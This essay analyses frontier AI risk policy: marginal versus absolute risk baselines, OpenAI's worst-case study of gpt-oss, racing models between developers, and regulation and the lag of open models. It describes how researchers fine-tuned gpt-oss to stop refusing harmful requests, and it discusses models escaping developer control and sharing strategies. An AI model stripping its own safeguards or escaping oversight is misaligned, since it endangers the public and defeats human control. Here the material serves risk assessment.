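All ten releases pass, but together they triple the risk. If an attack would kill a million people, expected deaths rise from 10,000 to 30,000 a year, though no single release adds more than 2,000. If the same limit of 3 applied to risk added since the pre-AI baseline, the second release would fail.

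If each of *n* releases adds *d* to the risk and developers tolerate an increase of up to *t* per release, every release passes as long as *d* ≤ *t*, while the total increase is *nd*. Because the rule doesn't limit the number of releases, a developer whose new model would add 6 could reach the same level by releasing three models that add 2 each.

This happens faster with several developers. One company that releases two such models a year needs five years to reach 30 in 1,000. Five companies working at that pace could get there in one year, because each release raises the baseline for the next company. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a developer can also raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model without considering the effect on others.

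However, the added risk doesn't always multiply with the number of companies. If all five released equally risky models on the same day, each adding 2, an attacker who needed only one model would be no better off than if one company had released one, so the risk would be 12 in 1,000 rather than 20. The risk rises when companies overtake one another in turn, which is roughly how the leading developers compete.

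### When a developer can relax without raising the total

A post-AI baseline is most reassuring when a rival's model already poses all the risk that a developer's own model would. For misuse of two equally capable models, this depends on the three conditions from Williams and colleagues: attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both.

Each condition corresponds to a part of a simple formula. Let *k* be the share of would-be attackers who know about the rival's model, and *s* the share of those who can easily switch to it. Let *r* be the risk if all attackers used the careful developer's model with its safeguards on, and *r*′ the higher risk from the rival's model. If the careful developer relaxes to the rival's level, total risk rises by

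Δ*R* = (1 − *ks*)(*r*′ − *r*) + *c*

where *c* is the extra danger from using the two models together. The increase is zero only if *k* and *s* are both 1 and *c* is 0. Suppose that *r* is 2 in 1,000 and *r*′ is 9, and that *k* and *s* are both 80%. Then 36% of attackers still depend on the careful developer's model, and relaxing its safeguards adds about 2.5 in 1,000 even if *c* is 0.

Attackers may not know about the rival's model if nobody has published what it can do. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its competitor clause, and attackers could learn from the announcement that a dangerous and poorly protected model exists.

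The extra danger *c* comes from combining models with different strengths. One model might be better at planning an experiment and another at working out why it failed, so an attacker who used both could get further than with either alone.

The formula does not cover accidents, where the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose two chatbots have 10 million users each, and without a certain safeguard, bad medical advice seriously harms one user in a million each year. If only the rival's chatbot lacks the safeguard, 10 people are harmed each year, and if the careful developer drops it too, 20 are. Williams and colleagues think structural risks, which arise from how models change institutions and incentives, might also grow with wider use.

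It also doesn't cover loss of control, where the risk grows with the number of models. If ten models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one would escape would be 9.6%. A company could truthfully say that its model was no more likely to escape than a rival's and still add almost a percentage point to the total. If similar training had given the models the same flaw, the tenth would add less. But Williams and colleagues warn that several escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies.

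### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI measured marginal risk in unusual detail before it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It would not be able to withdraw the models after release or stop people from retraining them, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues first tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

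OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with good technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build such a model from scratch. They used the company's training methods to reward the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on hacking challenges.

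For comparison, they used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, worked with them on further tests.

| Compared with | Biology results for the retrained gpt-oss |
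|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on unwritten laboratory knowledge, worse on OpenAI's other tests, about equal on average in SecureBio's |
| Other open-weight models | Close to at least one of them on three of OpenAI's tests, clearly better on the fourth, which was about troubleshooting experiments |
| Human experts | Better on long questions about biological threats, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures |

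In hacking, the extra training hardly helped, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but would probably be noticed on a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company examined whether attackers could push the model to the High level of its safety framework in biology, chemistry or hacking, and its safety committee concluded that they could not. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological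 capability, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

That conclusion is well supported if the baseline is other open models. It even errs on the side of caution, because Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to be dangerous but left the other open models as they were. Similar training would probably have made those models more dangerous too, so gpt-oss would have appeared to add less risk. But that would also mean that the open models already available posed more danger than the tests showed.

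The baseline also moved during the study. SecureBio compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528 and found that gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher. That comparison doesn't include Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because they came out after SecureBio had finished. Gaps this small are hard to measure, since some of the study's margins of error were several points wide. If ten successive models each scored four points above the last, a developer might call every one of them comparable to its predecessor, even though the tenth would score 40 points above the original baseline.

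The study provides less evidence about risk relative to a pre-AI baseline, because it relied on test scores and did not measure how much further novices got with gpt-oss than without any modern AI. Comparisons with experts give only a hint of that difference. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of the estimate for experts on the test of unwritten laboratory knowledge. Someone who thought lack of this knowledge was the main obstacle for amateurs could accept every number in the study and still find the release worrying.

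Even whether a model reaches the High level depends on a baseline. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful "counterfactual uplift", which means help beyond what they would have had without it. A novice without gpt-oss might still have had DeepSeek's model, so the uplift attributed to gpt-oss depends on whether the baseline includes DeepSeek's model.

Wallace and colleagues recognised part of the problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of open releases could reach a high or critical level without any clear jump. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

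### Why developers count alternatives

The best defence of post-AI baselines is that absolute risk is extremely hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues, who criticise comparisons with competitors, concede that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for good estimates. A developer may not know whether the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but may still be able to tell that two models give about equally useful answers.

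Older industries can set absolute limits because they have long records of failures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for the risk that a language model helps a terrorist.

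A similar difficulty arises in ordinary uses of AI. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) discusses organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often they can't measure how well either one performs, because the right answers are unknown, arrive too late or cost too much to collect. They can at least compare the two. But their AI system replaces the old process, whereas a new AI model joins the models already available, so showing that it is no worse than one of them does not show that total risk has stayed the same.

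Ignoring alternatives can also lead to restrictions that harm people for no benefit, as in the earlier example of the 500 patients. Suppose models that anyone can download have already raised the risk to 30 in 1,000. Withholding a new model that is no more dangerous would prevent no attacks, but measured against a pre-AI baseline, the model would still count as adding 20 in 1,000, which looks like a strong reason to withhold it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a company might be unable to keep to a fixed standard if its rivals did not.

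This defence is strongest when the alternative is an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it once it is released and anyone can test its abilities. It is weaker when the alternative is a rival's closed model, which may be less capable or better protected than it seems, and which the rival can still withdraw or improve.

### Using both baselines

A developer has good reason to report added risk against both baselines. It can use the comparison with a world without modern AI to judge whether the situation has become too dangerous, and the comparison with available models to estimate how much it alone could change by holding back.

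| Added against the pre-AI baseline | Added against the post-AI baseline | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Release with ordinary safeguards |
| Large | Large | Add strong safeguards or withhold the model |
| Large | Small | Keep inexpensive safeguards, warn the public, and seek better defences and limits on all developers |

A model could add little risk relative to the pre-AI baseline but a lot relative to the post-AI baseline only if earlier AI had made the world safer, for example by improving defences.

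A developer relying only on a post-AI baseline would get the last row of the table wrong. It might call its model safe when the danger is high and the model adds little to it. Anthropic's Risk Reports now have to assess both overall and marginal risk. GovAI sees this as a way for Anthropic to signal that the risk from the whole industry is too high, even if Anthropic goes ahead.

With a precautionary designation, the developer usually doesn't know what to put in the first column. It may still be able to fill in the second, because comparing two models on the same test is easier than estimating how many attacks either would cause. If no rival's model is nearly as capable, the developer has a strong reason to restrict its own while it investigates. If several equally capable models are already free to download, burdensome restrictions are harder to justify, but governments and defenders still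 need to know about the suspicion because it applies to those models too.

A limit on the total would also prevent the accumulation that a post-AI test misses. In the example with ten releases, a rule that no model may bring the total to more than 10 in 1,000 above the pre-AI baseline would stop the sequence after the fifth. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe limits that directly define how much risk is too much. For instance, the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage might not be allowed to rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a limit would still need a fixed baseline, because measuring the rise from the level of risk after the last model would allow the same ten small steps.

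Such a limit works badly as a promise by one company. A careless rival could use up the allowance with a single release, and the careful company would then have to withhold even models that would not increase the risk. A regulator could avoid this by applying the limit to everyone, but it would have the same difficulty estimating the total.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* tries to combine the two approaches without a regulator. It calls for the heaviest checks on open models that surpass the best closed ones, and much lighter checks on those well below them. That rule alone would let a dangerous model qualify for light checks once the leading companies moved further ahead. But the framework also has "red lines", which require a developer to suspend a release whatever its rivals have done, and it calls for developers to review periodically whether the combined effect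 of past releases warrants a different threshold. Each developer would have to do this itself, using what it can find out about other developers' models.

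## Whether competition pushes danger thresholds down

Developers that write their own limits have to decide how strict to be while their rivals decide the same thing. Many people fear a race to the bottom, in which each company relaxes its rules a little to keep up until none of them is careful. A developer with a strict capability threshold adds safeguards when a model has only modest dangerous abilities, while a developer with a lax threshold adds them later or never. Competition that pushes thresholds "down" therefore lowers the standard of caution by raising the level of ability that triggers safeguards.

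### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known mathematical version of this fear. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. Whatever precautions the losers took, the winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

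A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. But if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, the chance of disaster is higher by *ε*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

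*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

Safety can't exceed 1, so teams take no risks once *μ* reaches *en*. Below that point, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). This chance rises with the number of teams (*n*) and their enmity (*e*), and it falls as *μ* grows, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

The result changes if teams know more about one another.

| What teams know | The winner's safety level, up to 1 | Who takes risks |
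|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *μ*/(*en*) | Everyone equally |
| Their own capability | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | Teams with low capability |
| Everyone's capability | Lead over the second team, divided by *e* | A leader with a close rival |

The model gives these chances of disaster for a few settings:

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
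| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, which surprised the authors. Whether it is better for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the setting. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. When teams know only their own capability, enmity is 0.5 and *μ* is 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

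In the model, there is a single race with a single prize. No competitor sees a rival's choice and responds to it, and only the winner can cause harm. In reality, AI developers release new systems year after year, and one that comes second can still sell a dangerous system.

### What later models change

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a model of two competing states. The state with the better performance probably wins but may not. A parameter called decisiveness, *m*, sets how much a lead matters. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. If *m* is infinite, the better performer always wins, as in the 2013 model.

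Luck mostly makes the race safer, because competitors gain less by cutting corners. Luck also qualifies the warning about information. In one example with high enmity, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own, as long as *m* is below about 6. Competitors take fewer risks when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races.

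Their main historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

They also considered the case where the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, which is closer to AI developers' situation. Each side then invests less in safety. When neither side knows its own or the other's capabilities and enmity is 0.9, each side's safety level is 45% lower if both contribute equally to the outcome than if only the winner does.

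Economists have since modelled companies instead of states. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. In their model, above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to compare restraint by one lab with restraint by all. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing to use for making models more capable. When they race, each uses half, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would cut the chance to 6%. If only one lab followed that rule, its rivals would reduce the share they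 use this way from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%.

One lab would therefore achieve a reduction of 18 percentage points, which is large but only about 27% of what the common rule achieves. However, Gan assumes that each lab contributes separately to the total danger. Under the weakest-link formula, where only the riskiest model counts, one lab's restraint would help only by slowing the others.

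If one lab slows down, its rivals might not. In Gan's model, their response to a small slowdown depends on the number of labs and the size of the commercial prize. With two labs, the other always slows too. With three, the others slow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and they speed up if it is worth less. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times what each lab keeps for the others to slow.

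Gan also argues, contrary to a common assumption, that openness could slow labs down. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish later and less completely, and their findings would also reach foreign rivals.

### Two developers, two thresholds

A smaller example shows why these models differ on restraint. Developers A and B share a market worth 100, and each chooses a strict or a lax capability threshold. If both choose the same threshold, each gets 50. If only one is lax, it releases its AI models sooner and gets 60, leaving 40 for the other.

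A lax threshold also brings some chance of a catastrophe that leaves both companies with nothing. In the first two games below, that chance is the same whether one or both companies are lax, because dangerous users need only one poorly protected model. In the last game, each lax company adds a separate 30% risk, which might be the case for accidents or loss of control. The payoffs are averages that take the chance of catastrophe into account, and A's payoff is listed first.

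| Thresholds | 10% risk if anyone is lax | 20% risk if anyone is lax | 30% risk from each lax developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| A strict, B lax | 36, 54 | 32, 48 | 28, 42 |
| A lax, B strict | 54, 36 | 48, 32 | 42, 28 |
| Both lax | 45, 45 | 40, 40 | 24.5, 24.5 |

At 10%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by being lax whatever the other does, so both are lax and get 45 each instead of 50.

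At a 20% risk, the developers face a coordination game. If B is strict, A gets 50 by being strict and only 48 by being lax. If B is lax, A should be lax too. It is therefore stable for both to be strict or for both to be lax. A does better by matching a strict B once the risk *p* exceeds one in six, the point where 60(1 − *p*) = 50.

With separate risks of 30%, each developer should be strict even if the other is not.

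A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar calculation for a race to superintelligence. If winning has value *W* and a catastrophe does harm *D*, the race becomes a coordination game once the chance of catastrophe exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This crossover point is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and it does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival. A commenter objects that some people may value victory as much as they fear catastrophe, which would raise the crossover point to 50%.

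The crossover also depends on whose losses count. The table includes only the developers' losses, although much of the harm would fall on other people. Developers can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma at a level of danger the public would find intolerable.

### Repetition and matching promises

Developers that compete repeatedly can punish each other for carelessness. We can treat the payoffs in the 10% game as profits for one three-month round. If each developer stays strict until the other turns lax, and then stays lax for good, the first to turn lax gains 4 in that round and loses 5 in every later round. Staying strict is worthwhile as long as each developer values profit in the next round at least 44% as much as profit in the present one.

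That assumes the victim notices at once. If cheating goes unnoticed for *k* rounds, the condition becomes *δᵏ* ≥ 4/9, where *δ* is how much a developer values each round relative to the one before. With *δ* at 0.8, both developers stay strict if cheating is caught within nine months, but not if it takes a year. A developer that expects to win the whole market soon has a low *δ*, so repetition does little to restrain it.

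In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach similar results in a fuller model. Two firms can speed up or slow down at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed pace, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At moderate risk, both are possible. At high risk, firms can sustain restraint, and racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

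In one moderate-risk example, a leader gets 0.3396 per unit of current profit if it slows while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races too. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off if both slowed down.

They also studied firms that can hide their latest models until release. At moderate risk, these firms hold back only if the delay before release is short. That is a serious problem for AI developers because they use their models internally before anyone outside sees them.

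Matching promises can work faster than punishment. If two developers each promise to be strict only if the other is, neither can gain by being lax alone, as with the islanders and their dykes. Few of the competitor clauses described earlier contain such a promise, since most only let a developer relax when a rival is careless.

### When the prediction comes true

The substitution argument assumes that a rival's behaviour is fixed. That is correct in the 10% game, because B will be lax whatever A does. Being strict lowers A's profit there without lowering the risk. In the game with separate risks, A is better off being strict even if B is lax.

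In the 20% game, the argument can be self-fulfilling. Being strict is worthwhile for A only if it thinks B is at least 80% likely to be strict. Suppose B would have been strict, but A puts the chance at 70% and chooses a lax threshold. B's best response is then to be lax too. A can point to B's behaviour as proof that restraint would have been useless, and nobody will see what B would have done if A had been strict. If A had visibly and believably committed to being strict, B's best response would have been to be strict too.

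A needs less trust as the danger grows. If the risk were 30% with everything else the same, A would need to be only about 47% confident. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms are also unsure whether a rival is rational enough to stop at all. Both firms race until disaster strikes if trust is low, but they may either stop at once or race to disaster if trust is moderate.

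People in a laboratory game behaved somewhat like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

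Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They responded to their opponent instead. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had just chosen it. Falling behind also tended to make players less careful.

The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so they are only suggestive. Each player in the game also bore their own risk, whereas a catastrophe would harm everyone. But if executives react to rivals in the same way, one company's decision to relax its restrictions could lead others to do the same, even when the danger is plain.

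### Signs of a slide

It is hard to tell whether real thresholds have weakened, partly because companies write them differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules for hacking. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add, so the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy named hacking as a possible danger but set no threshold for it, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Each company can say it has thresholds, but outsiders can't easily tell whose are weakest.

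Some evidence also suggests that competition does not simply push danger thresholds down. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the leading laboratories have invested more in safety than any law required. They did this while competing hard. But they also define the risks, judge their own compliance and revise their commitments alone, so little would stop them from weakening those commitments later.

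### Verification

A developer that can check its rivals is less likely to relax its own precautions because it wrongly suspects them of cheating, and more likely to catch real cheating in time to respond. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a repeated race in which customers abandon a product if it is exposed as unsafe. Suppose two teams share a market worth 10 per round, safety costs 1, and an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast. If both are safe, each makes 4. If one cheats, it makes 6 if undetected and nothing if caught, so a chance of detection above one in three is enough to deter it, at least if there is no larger prize at the end of the race.

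Transparency can also cause problems. *Racing to Ruin* shows that faster detection can at first undermine an agreement to stop, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping together becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. Emery-Xu and his co-authors warn that close rivals may take more risks if they learn how close they are. Auditors could reduce that danger by publishing whether a company met a standard without revealing how capable its best model is.

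Auditors also need a standard to check companies against. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, measured in a shared way, that companies could make stricter but not looser. For hacking, they estimate the extra harm a model would cause in a year, though many of their inputs are illustrative. For automated AI research, they would watch for a break in the rate of progress. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a defensible minimum, which is a serious gap because biological risk was the reason for Anthropic's ASL-3 designation.

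Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators desks and employee-like access at every leading AI company, and has committed Anthropic to doing so. He cites bank supervisors as a precedent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the critic Dave Karpf replies that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it. He adds that evaluators paid a fraction of what the employees around them earn would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited.

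### Agreements between competitors

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took a step towards a common standard by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, and Gan notes that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord could make development safer, but labs would race just as hard.

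The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Agreements between rivals on how they will behave can violate competition law, and Gan cites a law firm, Crowell & Moring, that thinks the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. But guidance from the US Department of Justice allows a "rule of reason" for qualifying joint ventures and work on standards, under which authorities weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

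A shared test for dangerous abilities is probably easiest to defend under competition law, especially if each company still decides what to release. A joint promise to withhold models looks more like an agreement to limit output, which competition authorities treat with much more suspicion. Gan thinks the law should distinguish pacing and safety standards from deals on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Established companies could use a safety agreement to keep out newcomers. If a government imposed the standard, companies would not need to negotiate it with competitors.

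### Disclosure or a minimum standard

In the 10% game, a penalty above 4 for being lax would make strictness the best response to a strict rival, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A penalty above 9 would make strictness the best choice whatever the rival does. But the law would need a definition of "lax" that applies to every developer, and most American legislation doesn't include one.

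California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the framework must describe how the developer defines its own risk thresholds. Developers must also report whether a model reached those thresholds, according to another analysis for the legislature. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty for violations.

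The law can therefore penalize a company for breaking its own rules but not for writing weak ones. The threat of penalties makes companies' promises more believable, but may also give them a reason to promise less. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, calls it a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

Anterola and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But the definition doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be before a developer has to act. Morrison Foerster's 2026 summary of Illinois's SB 315 describes annual independent audits, which California and New York don't require. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the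 AI policy publication Transformer, the federal proposals go further, and each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Minimum safety standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Publish a framework and comply with it | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a framework | No |
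| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar, with independent audits from 2028 | No |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Proposed | Evaluations, and a regulator that could block models | No binding standard |
| MONITOR Act (federal) | Proposed | Government approval before release | Yes, through approval |
| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Possibly, if the regulator uses its powers |

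Companies can't be sure in advance what a regulator with the power to block models will accept, so that power is not quite the same as a published minimum. But unlike disclosure laws, it takes the final decision away from the developer.

Amodei wants federal law to include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him that states should be able to set stricter rules, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they carelessly cause.

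### Developers abroad

An American minimum standard would not bind a Chinese developer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement on AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that mistrust between rival powers prevents credible verification.

A minimum safety standard for American developers can still do some good. Suppose two American developers each pose a risk of 9 in 1,000 and a less capable foreign developer poses a risk of 6 in 1,000. If dangerous users always choose the riskiest model, a standard that cuts each American developer's risk to 2 lowers the total risk from 9 to 6 in 1,000. That benefit lasts until the foreign developer catches up, but the standard would keep reducing accidents with American models after that. It would also stop American companies from using one another as an excuse for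 weak precautions.

Being behind may not be enough to make foreign developers cut corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models technology races between states, finds that a lagging state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. The leader may also be able to offer something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides gain more by keeping it than by breaking it.

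The temptation to break a pact against racing is greatest when the danger seems small. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, so racing is more attractive when the chance of catastrophe is low. A precautionary designation is therefore a weak basis for such a pact, because it leaves the danger unproven.

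## How long rivals take to match a restricted model

In 2026 the leading open-weight models typically matched scores that closed models had reached two to seven months earlier. (A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and sells access.) Closed rivals often caught up within weeks. This is good support for the first premise of the substitution argument, that a comparable model will soon be available elsewhere, but a few months can still matter. In the earlier invented example, a dangerous model adds 10 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. Withholding it for a year lowers that year's chance by 3.3 in 1,000 if an equally dangerous rival arrives after four months, and by 5.8 in 1,000 if it arrives after seven.

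### Closed rivals and open-weight rivals

Epoch AI, a research group, combines each model's results on many benchmark tests into one score. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 156.6 two weeks later. Meta took two months to come within 0.2 points of Opus 4.6. These score differences are all smaller than the margins of error.

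Closed developers sometimes fall further behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google did not come as close to the leaders again until October, when its Gemini 4 Argon tied Claude Fable 5.1, a model about six weeks older. But even though Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched its hacking ability within weeks.

A closed rival gives the cautious developer's customers an alternative, but it helps dangerous users only if its safeguards are weaker. Even then, its developer can strengthen them or ban people who misuse the model. How soon attackers get an alternative that nobody can take away depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up.

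### How analysts count a lag

The simplest formula is

*L* = *D* − *T*

where *D* is the day an open-weight model comes out and *T* is the earliest day on which any closed model had reached the same score. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. If GLM-5.2 is as good as Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 February, the lag is 131 days, or 4.3 months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this formula to a general index of ability. It found lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 days for Amazon Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December Raschka put it 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since.

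Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, so its figure includes the wait between releases. If a new open model came out every four months and was always three months behind at release, the lag would grow from three months to seven before the next release, for an average of five.

The measured gap also depends on what counts as a match. Epoch AI recalculates its scores many times from random samples of the results, and counts an open model as matching a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. By that generous rule, open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. The average rises to six months if the open model must have the higher actual score. Epoch AI had found an average gap of three months from 2023 to October 2025, so the gap in general ability seems to have widened slightly.

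### British tests of hacking ability

The gap between open and closed models narrowed in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this gap in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

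One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each checking a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 would normally require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, which puts it four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

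The other tests use simulated computer networks, in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack alone. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The best closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

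The larger gap suggests that open models are weaker at long attacks than at single tasks. AISI considers this result less reliable because it has only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. And the networks have no active defenders, so a well-protected company would probably be harder for every model to attack.

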